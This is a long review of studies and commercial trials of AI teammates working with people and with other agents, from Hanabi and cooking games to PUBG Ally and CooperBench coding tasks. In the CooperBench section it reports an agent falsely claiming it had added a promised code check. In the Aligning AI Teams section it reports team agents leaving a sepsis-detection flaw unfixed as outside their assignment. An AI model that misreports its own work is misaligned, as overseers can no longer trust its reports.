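Unlike the other agents, DeepSeek R1 had no training on Hanabi. In two-player games with the conventions, it averaged 9.91 points, but its median score was zero. At least half of these games therefore ended with all lives lost after the model made three mistakes. It often played well with the proxy in the other games, which must have averaged about 20 points.

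In three-player games, R1 scored slightly higher than every other agent tested under the challenge's limits. However, Dizdarević and colleagues ran it for only 100 games, and its lead over the next agent, which scored 14.03 points, is too small to mean much.

The proxies represent a particular kind of player, because all the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, a large collection of techniques that enthusiasts on the site learn and combine. The released two-player games average 23.4 points, compared with an earlier figure of 17 for pairs on the same site. None scored below 13, so the sample contains no lost games. An agent that does well with the proxies has shown that it can play with skilled members of one community, who may be very different from casual beginners.

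A proxy can react to an unexpected move later in the same game because its network accounts for the game so far. But, like the kitchen proxies, it can't adapt to an agent over several games, and it has no opinion of its partner. The researchers still had to test the proxies in games with real people, which they call the ultimate validation.

Asking a language model to act like a person isn't a reliable substitute for human teammates. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the small open models either cooperated a lot in both situations or cooperated more when partners changed.

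### Playing with newer models

The three kitchen agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier. People have played with newer ones mostly in games without a fast clock.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) paired students with GPT-5 or with another person for 50 rounds. The players took turns as director, who describes an item, and matcher, who has to identify it. Two people who do this repeatedly usually form a convention by shortening a long description to a private name. Nobody told the students whether their partner was human, and those with GPT-5 waited for a random time before the game, as if the software were looking for another player. People formed conventions with other people, and models with other models, but people and models did not form them with each other. Fifty rounds should give a partner plenty of time to adapt, so this is a harder test than a first meeting.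 The researchers recruited 168 students but kept data from 109 because many pairs lost a player before the end.

Quiz teams face a different problem, which is deciding when to believe a teammate. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people chose AI teammates for a trivia contest from a pool of systems built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. They trusted the systems too little more often than too much. When one of the two AI teammates agreed with a person's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team rejected the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A second AI teammate can evidently make a team worse if it agrees with a person's mistake. Errors in the bonus rounds fell from 28% to 18% with practice.

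People also played Werewolf with language models in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026). The people gave more compliant answers than the models on a test of group behavior. Wins and survival followed broadly the same pattern as in games between models alone, which gives some support to using model-only games as a preview of games with people.

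Some evaluations have people judge an agent's behavior without playing alongside it. Liu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration*, built MonTA, a kitchen agent with a fast monitor that checks for conflicts about seven times per second and calls GPT-4o only when it finds one. GPT-4o then decides who should give way and, if necessary, writes an instruction to the person. Thirty-two volunteers rated these instructions in 20 prepared scenes and found them reasonable and consistent in nearly three-quarters. In some scenes they disagreed about whether the person or the agent should move aside. MonTA's game scores in the paper come from playing with a simple program, so they don't show whether people would follow its instructions while busy cooking. People in the burger experiment paid little attention to messages, which adds to the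 doubt.

### Short sessions and inexperienced players

A typical experiment shows how people get on with an agent in the first few minutes.

| Study | Partner | People | Amount of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Language model | 68 | 6 scored games, about 20 minutes in all |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Language model | 68 | 8 games of about 2 minutes |
| Li and colleagues | Language model | 30 | 90-second games |
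| Roessling and colleagues | Trained agent | 176, plus 62 human pairs | 20 games |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | Trained agents | 73 | 6 games, median session 34 minutes |

Other tests of trained agents are equally brief. Participants in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) played four 80-second games, and the 25 participants in *NestRL* (2026) were told to expect about 15 minutes. Short games are enough to test how well partners cooperate when they first meet, but they leave little time to see an agent adapt. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) therefore used four-minute games, which also make scores depend less on luck.

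*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that human pairs in *Overcooked* improved from game to game as they worked out shared strategies. Teams of a person and a capable trained agent stayed at about the same level, because the agent could do most of the work from the start. Comparing human and artificial partners after two games would therefore favour the agent more than comparing them after twenty.

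Nearly all these experiments pair one person with one agent. One exception, *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), also puts two people in a team with a trained agent, in sessions of about an hour. The agent then has to adapt to habits the two people may be forming with each other.

Payment affects how people play. Roessling and colleagues paid 20 cents for every soup the team delivered, and the 2024 burger experiment gave bonuses to the top quarter of players. These rewards keep people working, but they also give them a reason to take over from a clumsy partner instead of teaching it or waiting. Players at home, who can stop at any time, might react differently.

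Many participants are also new to the game, including six of the 25 in *NestRL* and nearly half of the people who played the bomb game in pairs. An experiment that recruits mostly beginners could rank an agent above a human expert, even if the order would reverse with expert participants. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two trained Hanabi agents and a group of human experts, each with more than 500 hours of play, played with strangers of varying skill. To hide which players were programs, the agents waited longer before moves they were unsure of. Both agents outscored the experts overall. The agents generally did better with non-experts, but the experts had a clear lead when their partners were also experts, although there were few games in each group.

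## AI teammates in commercial games

Since 2025, several game companies have had ordinary players test AI teammates that understand speech. These players use their own slang, and a company can't drop the uncooperative ones from its results. Most public information about these teammates comes from the companies that make them or supply their technology, and few of the claims include measurements.

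### From a spoken request to an action

In January 2025, the South Korean company Krafton announced PUBG Ally, an AI teammate for its game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. The game is a battle royale, a shooting game in which players land on a map, search for weapons and fight until one player or team is left. Seasoned Gaming's *PUBG to Introduce A.I. Driven “Co-Playable Characters”* (2025) describes a demonstration video in which a player asks aloud for a vest, ammunition and a vehicle. Ally spots enemies and provides covering fire.

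Two Krafton developers explained the system in an interview with NVIDIA, the chip company that supplies much of Ally's software. A player might say, "I'm out of ammo, bring me some."

1. A speech-recognition model turns the words into text.
2. A language model with 2 billion parameters reads the text and asks the game for the facts it needs, such as Ally's own condition and the items nearby. The game answers in plain sentences, for example that Ally has 24 of 30 bullets in its magazine.
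3. The language model writes a reply, which another model speaks aloud, and chooses an action.
4. A behaviour tree, which is a set of branching rules of the kind that has long controlled game characters, takes Ally to the player with the ammunition. If an enemy appears on the way, these rules aim and shoot without waiting for the language model.

Events in the match can also trigger the language model, so Ally sometimes speaks or acts without being asked. Ally divides work in a similar way to the kitchen agents with fast and slow parts.

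All the models run on the player's computer. Krafton also tried larger models in data centres, but they often answered too slowly for a live match. An earlier NVIDIA announcement, reposted by TechPowerUp, named a model with 8 billion parameters. Krafton probably moved to a smaller one because the model has to share the graphics card's memory with the game.

Krafton limited Ally to one map, one mode and a fixed list of items to make the task manageable for such a small model. The developers gave a much larger model a written description of the map, the weapons and Ally's abilities, then trained the small model on the larger one's answers. The training also taught the small model to check the match's current state instead of relying on what it had read earlier. Ally gets the match state directly from the game's data, so it can't misread the screen.

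### Forty thousand matches in internet cafés

Krafton's chief AI officer, Lee Kang-wook, described the early testing in Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. The company rented entire internet cafés and recruited more than 1,000 PUBG players, who played about 40,000 matches with development versions of Ally. Each player averaged just under 40 matches, far more than in most laboratory experiments. But Krafton kept replacing Ally with improved versions, so the matches are poor evidence of how people adapt to a partner that stays the same.

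Krafton first scored Ally with its own metric, a weighted sum of measurements of Ally's dialogue and actions, but testers' rankings differed considerably from the metric's predictions. Krafton then released several versions with each update, asked players about them, and changed the weights to match what players valued. Lee gave no figures for the mismatch, but it is a reason to be wary of automatic teamwork scores that nobody has compared with players' opinions.

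The developers also automatically checked whether Ally's speech matched its actions. They used surveys and written comments to compare candidate models in live matches, but the interview doesn't give the results of these comparisons.

### The public beta

Krafton opened a two-week public beta on 17 June 2026 in which each player teamed up with one AI character, Ella, in a mode called Ally Duo. tbreak's *PUBG’s New AI Teammate Is Live* reports that a match had up to 64 participants, including the AI companions and ordinary bots. A win in this mode is therefore not comparable with a win in the normal game, where most opponents may be people. The mode also required an NVIDIA RTX graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory, which excluded many players with cheaper or different hardware.

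The player comments Krafton has shared come from earlier playtests, and many are about Ally's memory. Ally keeps a profile of each player, including their name, favourite weapons and usual landing places, and a record of their earlier matches. One player asked Ally to look for a Beryl rifle and found that it looked for one in later matches without a reminder. Another mentioned their name once, and Ally used it in the next match. Krafton selected these comments, so they show that players noticed the memory when it worked, but not how often it failed.

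A TechRadar writer (2026) was not impressed with the mode at launch, though this was one person's early impression.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a paper on Ally that Krafton's team released in September 2026. The Ally paper covers nearly 39,000 sessions, and surveyed players gave Ally a score of +25.1 points when asked whether they would recommend it. If this is a standard net promoter score, the share of enthusiastic players exceeded the share of critical ones by about 25 percentage points. That is a favourable result, but people who enjoy a new feature may be more likely to keep playing and answer a survey about it. The score also doesn't show whether Ally helped them play better.

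In July, the head of Krafton's game AI research told reporters that players dislike bots that are too good. 곽 (2026), in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that Krafton is exploring skill levels for Ally that range from just filling an empty place in a team to playing as well as a person. The company aims to make a partner that people want to play with, which fits the preference for the rule-based partner in the Hanabi experiment.

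### Voice-controlled squads

Ubisoft (2025) announced a playable prototype called *Teammates* on 21 November 2025, after testing it privately with a few hundred players. The player gives spoken orders to two squad members, Pablo and Sofia, who take cover, attack from the side and help solve puzzles. A third character, Jaspar, explains the story, guides lost players and changes the game's settings. Hypebeast's *Ubisoft Debuts Prototype Game With Voice-Controlled AI Teammates* (2025) reports that the prototype uses Google's Gemini and Ubisoft's own software. The developers write each character's background and motives, and the characters improvise within those limits.

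According to Engadget's *Ubisoft made a prototype game with voice-controlled AI teammates*, *Teammates* builds on the talking characters that Ubisoft and NVIDIA demonstrated in 2024. Ubisoft treats the prototype as research for future games and plans to keep testing and developing the technology. Luo and colleagues note that there is no controlled study of its effects. The announcement is good evidence that the prototype worked well enough for outsiders to play, but it doesn't show that the squad members were useful to them.

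Qualcomm, another chip company, has added a similar system to the cooperative shooter *Starship Troopers: Extermination*. Qualcomm engineer Murali Mantravadi was scheduled to present the work at the AI and Games Conference in November 2026, in a talk titled *Brains on the Battlefield*. The language model receives the player's order with a short description of the match, the soldiers' personalities and what they can perceive. It then writes one plan for the whole squad, including what the soldiers say. The game's existing code handles basic mechanics such as movement. The talk's abstract presents the system as a case study for developers and includes no test results.

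In Ally and the *Starship Troopers* squad, the language model interprets the player's requests, and older game code does the moving and shooting. This lets a company add a language model to a finished game without rewriting it, and the character doesn't stand still under fire when the model is slow to respond. However, the teammate can only perform actions that the code already supports, even if the model interprets a request correctly.

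The design also makes it hard to tell how much the language model contributes. A player who praises Ally may be responding to its aim, which comes from the behaviour tree. Similarly, soldiers who follow one shared plan don't have to agree on tactics, so a well-coordinated squad would be weak evidence that separate LLM agents can cooperate.

### Slang, impatience and players who test the limits

Participants in the laboratory kitchens often had only a few fixed messages, but people in a PUBG match use short commands, abbreviations and nicknames for places, often during a fight. Krafton therefore studied how players talk in English, Korean and Chinese communities and asked language experts to review the results. To train the Korean version, Krafton used A.X K1, a government-backed model with 519 billion parameters that it had helped develop.

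Gunfire, poor microphones and other voices in the room can also garble a spoken order before it reaches the language model. Inven Global listed delays and mistakes in speech recognition among the problems the beta still had to address, along with whether Ally reacts naturally in combat. A laboratory test that gives the model clean text does not capture these speech recognition errors.

Krafton found that players consistently valued quick responses, and its developers concluded that speed mattered more in a match than broad reasoning ability. The company has not shown that a small, fast model makes better decisions than a large, slow one, but a better decision won't help players who lose interest while waiting for it.

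Some people also experiment on an AI partner, like the participants who deliberately blocked Carroll and colleagues' agents. A company has to expect this from customers, especially when a character can talk. Krafton made players accept a separate notice before using Ally and described safety as its main standard throughout development. Neither Lee nor the developers NVIDIA interviewed reported how often players got Ally to say or do something unsuitable.

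### How often a spoken order works

Tencent has published more detailed measurements for an AI companion in its shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite*. *F.A.C.U.L.* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first sends each order to a small language classifier, which sorts it into known types of action and target. If the classifier is confident, the game acts on the result. Otherwise, a larger language model writes a short program from basic actions such as moving, attacking or opening a door.

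The companion also has to find the object that the player means. If the order mentions a box near a red sofa in a motel, the system first locates the motel, then the sofa, and then a box close to it. It compares the player's words with labels and pictures of objects in the game, and also uses the player's position and the direction they are facing.

To test the system, Wei and colleagues collected 2,550 spoken orders from 100 game sessions. Players marked the companion's responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and experienced players corrected the failed responses to provide the right answers for the test. The table compares ways of interpreting the orders, a step that comes before the system searches for the object.

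| Method | Correct | Orders handled per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 74.9% | about 1,670 | about 410 ms |
| Language model trained on the game, 1.5 billion parameters | 90.8% | 245 | 392 ms |
| General language model, 7 billion parameters | 80.7% | 46 | 423 ms |
| Classifier, with the trained model for difficult orders | 88.6% | 813 | 470 ms |

Training on the game mattered more than model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was 64.2% accurate before this training, and afterwards it beat a model more than four times as large. The combined method, which pairs the language model with a classifier, used the language model for 402 of the 2,550 orders. It was slightly slower than the language model alone but could serve over three times as many players with the same hardware, which saves Tencent money.

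With the search for objects included, the full system carried out 87.2% of orders correctly and took about 613 milliseconds. An average session contained about 25 orders, so a player would see roughly three mistakes per session. The harm depends on the order, since a companion that brings the wrong item does less harm than one that runs into the open during a fight.

The test may also overstate how well the system performs. When players approved a response, the researchers seem to have used the companion's own action as the right answer, which would favour methods that behave like the version the players used. Players can also give bad orders. A good human teammate might object to one, but this test would count the objection as a mistake.

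Wei and colleagues also asked 24 regular players to compare the companion with a random human teammate, a companion controlled from a menu of fixed commands, and playing alone. The players liked the talking companion and human teammates best overall and found them the most helpful for winning. They preferred the talking companion for interaction, carrying out commands and casual play. The menu-controlled companion came last on most questions.

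The researchers chose these players partly because they had all used the talking companion before, so people who had tried it and given up were probably missing. The comparison with strangers also favours an obedient partner. In *Arena Breakout*, one player may want to fight for equipment while another wants to avoid enemies, and a human stranger doesn't have to give way. An AI companion can avoid the disagreement by adopting the player's goal.

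The menu-controlled companion is the more useful comparison because it comes closest to removing the language model while keeping an AI partner. The study reports which type of partner players thought helped them win, but not how often they won with each. To measure win rates, a company could randomly assign players to a talking companion, the same companion with a command menu, or a human stranger, and compare their results against similar opponents. Krafton's survey score and Ubisoft's playtest don't provide this comparison either.

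## Whether game results predict teamwork outside games

Even a reliable win rate would only show that an AI teammate helps people in one game. The same agent might do much worse on a software project or in a group of students.

The argument for using games is that researchers can control the scoring, the starting position and the partner. In Cat and Dog, they can even calculate the best move with a stranger, which nobody can do for a software project. But games get this control by leaving out parts of real teamwork. Their rules rarely change halfway through, players usually know what their team is trying to achieve, and losing has only minor consequences. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of 22 social games with clear outcomes, acknowledges that many real interactions, such as settling a disagreement or building trust over a long time, can't be reduced to a score.

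### Two coding agents on one project

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teamwork on ordinary programming. They wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task asks two agents to add one new feature each, and the two features are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. In one task, both agents have to change how a program saves images, one to make the images editable and the other to add backups.

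Each agent sees only its own feature and works on a separate copy of the project. The agents can message each other at any time. At the end, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merge works and the code passes all the tests.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, both 2025 models, succeeded about 25% of the time when they divided the work of implementing two features. A single agent that implemented both features succeeded about twice as often. Models in *The Collaboration Gap* also did worse when they had to solve a maze with a copy of themselves than when they solved it alone.

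In the version for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten of these tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for the agents. The need to merge work, which a single agent doesn't face, therefore probably doesn't explain the agents' low score by itself. People may have been better programmers, so the researchers looked separately at tasks where each agent could implement its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half of these as pairs. Ordinary unreliability would explain that only if each agent failed about 29% of the time at a feature it had already implemented alone.

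Larger teams did worse, as they did in Hanabi. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brings another feature that has to pass its tests, independent mistakes would lower success to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The rest of the decline would have to come from agents interfering with each other's work.

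### What the messages achieved

Results from the survival games would have been a misleading guide to how much messages help coding agents. In ALEM and AgentWorld, teams did far worse when they couldn't talk. The coding agents tested by Khatua and colleagues spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but removing the messages made no significant difference to their success.

The messages did reduce merge conflicts. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for those that didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. But agents can agree on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines between them and still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use. In ALEM, a joint task mostly requires agreeing on a place and a turn, which may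 be why messages helped so much more there.

Better prompts also seem to help more in games than in coding tasks. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measured how much performance 11 models lose when two players each hold part of the information in a cooperative game. It traces the loss to the conversation rather than weak reasoning, and reports that one added prompt recovered part of it. The paper suggests that prompts alone could recover much of the performance lost by working teams of agents. On the coding tasks in CooperBench, better prompts brought only marginal improvements.

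### Similar failures in code and in games

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts and gave each a main cause.

In 42% of them, an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. Models playing *Decrypto* similarly failed to act on their own predictions about the opponent.

Broken commitments accounted for 32%. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Diplomacy players also break promises, but in that game it's hard to tell betrayal from incompetence. The coding agents had nothing to gain by misleading each other, so their broken promises suggest that models often fail to do what they said they would even when they aren't trying to deceive.

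The remaining 26% came from poor messages, such as unanswered questions and information that arrived too late to use. Outdated messages also caused problems in AgentWorld. Agents can also reply to a warning without heeding it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner that adding a certain section would create a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including the first agent's part, and went ahead.

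These parallels are suggestive, but the categories are broad enough to describe failures in almost any team, including a human one. The categories also depend on judgement. The conference version of CooperBench, for example, combines broken commitments with wrong expectations and adds a new type, trouble with the tools programmers use to share code. Some of what looked like poor teamwork may therefore have been poor tool use, much as some mistakes in Hanabi came from bad record-keeping. Even identical failures in games and at work wouldn't show that the models that cooperate best in games also cooperate best at work.

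### Comparing the same models in both settings

A better test is to give the same models both games and practical work, and check whether their scores on the two correlate. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) does this for visual reasoning, with 25 models. For teamwork, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens tested 41 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026).

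The models first played six games from behavioural economics. In one of them, the weakest-link game, ten copies of a model each choose an effort *e* from 0 to 10. Player *i* then receives

2 × min(e₁, …, e₁₀) − eᵢ

If all ten players choose an effort of 10, each gets 10 points. If one player chooses 3 instead, that player gets 3 points and the other nine lose 4 each. High effort is best for the group, but it makes sense for a player only if they can count on everyone else. Human groups usually settle at an effort of about 3 or 4.

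The same models then did simulated research. Four small teams of agents worked in sequence, under a shared budget, to analyse an artificial dataset and write a report. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the right answers. Models that chose higher effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports. Models that invested in their team in another game, where one poor contribution can ruin the group's output, also did better than models that played greedily.

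Kumar and colleagues still found these links after controlling for several other factors, and they conclude that cooperativeness is distinct from general ability. The games typically took one sixty-seventh of the time and used far fewer tokens, so they could be an efficient way to screen models before putting them to work in teams.

This is much better evidence than a list of similar failures, but it covers a narrow kind of cooperation. The players only chose numbers, so the games could not reveal the misunderstandings about plans and code that agents had in CooperBench. A model that always picks 10 also gets a perfect effort score without considering its partners. With six games and three measures of report quality, there are 18 possible links between game results and report quality, and some could appear by chance. Many of the 41 models come from the same families, none is a leading commercial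 model, and the research task was a simulation.

Results also depend on the game. Play was close to the best outcome for the group 64% of the time in the weakest-link game but only 0.5% in a game about sharing a limited resource. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* likewise found handovers easier than simultaneous actions. A single average cooperation score could therefore be a poor predictor of teamwork in a job that consists mostly of handovers.

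*CoCoBench* (2026) looked for a common ability behind four parts of teamwork: dividing tasks, doing them in order, keeping out of each other's way and handing things over. In 897 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores for these parts were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. All the attempts came from one model, so the result doesn't show whether models that are good at one part also tend to be good at the others.

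It is also unclear how much a teamwork game adds to an ordinary test of ability. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found no correlation between eight models' general ratings and their results in a cooperative task with ten copies of each model. But with eight models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.7. *AI GameStore* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between seven models' social reasoning in games and their scores on a theory-of-mind test, which does not measure teamwork. Its overall game ranking agreed even more closely with a general index of model ability (0.94), so the 0.82 correlation may mostly reflect that stronger models do better at everything. The improvement in a group guessing game after training on Hanabi also does not show whether gains extend outside games, because both tasks are games.

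### When nobody checks the whole system

Unlike a Hanabi player, a member of a software team can easily assume that the team's result is someone else's responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with five Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*. A manager agent split a project among eight coding agents, and the researchers compared the result with a single agent's work.

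One project was a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide how many missed cases to accept.

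Teams generally missed more cases than single agents did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents than for a single agent, and 36 points lower for Opus 4.7. For Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, even though the researchers counted a run as tested if any agent had tested the program, which should have favoured a team of nine. When agents in teams found that the program missed patients, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to treat it as outside their assignment.

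They then tried different ways of organising the team. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, in percentage points across all five models. The last column shows the difference remaining after allowing for whether anyone tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain not explained by testing and fixing |
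|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

One of the eight coders served as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Having a safety lead closed the gap on average, though the effect was uneven for two of the models. The improvement was more reliable when the manager also set out the safety requirements in a document. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

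The experiment gives good evidence that naming a lead helps, because the researchers changed the arrangement and measured the result. The reason it helps is less certain, because the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts also had access to each program's results. Those results may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

A second project, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, gives another reason to be cautious about predictions from games. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis project but the smallest on the recommender, at 3 points. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on the recommender than on the sepsis project. If a team's behaviour on one software project doesn't predict its behaviour on another,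 its behaviour in a card game is unlikely to be a better predictor.

### How an AI member changes a group

Game experiments with one human player can't show how an agent affects relations between people. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), by Nia Nixon and colleagues, compared 16 groups of two students and an AI with 17 groups of three students. Each group discussed a moral dilemma involving a mountain rescue by text chat for 18 minutes. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, playing a fixed character.

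*A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) summarises the results. The AI talked the most and added the least new information. Students in groups with the AI responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status than students in the all-human groups. Students felt less valued the more the AI dominated the conversation.

Graffius accepts these findings for the setting tested but objects to a general conclusion about AI teammates. The groups with an AI had only two people, which by itself changes how a conversation runs. Nobody varied how much the AI talked, so its dominance may not have caused the students' discomfort. The study also lacks strong measures of whether the groups made worse decisions, and a team could have these problems and still score well.

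The effect also depends on how the AI behaves. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), people picked up language from an AI that joined their conversation. When the AI was unhelpful, teams stayed more cohesive, judging by their use of words such as "we", if its voice sounded robotic rather than human. The paper suggests that people find it easier to exclude an obviously artificial teammate.

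First impressions can also change. A later experiment, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), followed 17 student teams over five weekly sessions and limited the AI to about 30% of the turns. In nine teams the AI challenged ideas that everyone had accepted too quickly, and in eight it invited quiet members to speak. Students always rated the inviting AI as less helpful. But its teams' ratings for how well they worked together started lower than those of the other teams and finished higher.

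A single session would have favoured the challenging AI, and most game experiments last only one session. But the reversal is based on students' own ratings in a small number of teams, and the experiment had no all-human groups. The researchers also revised both versions of the AI after the first session. They argue that this doesn't bias the comparison between the versions because both changed at the same time, but the revision may have improved the inviting AI more.
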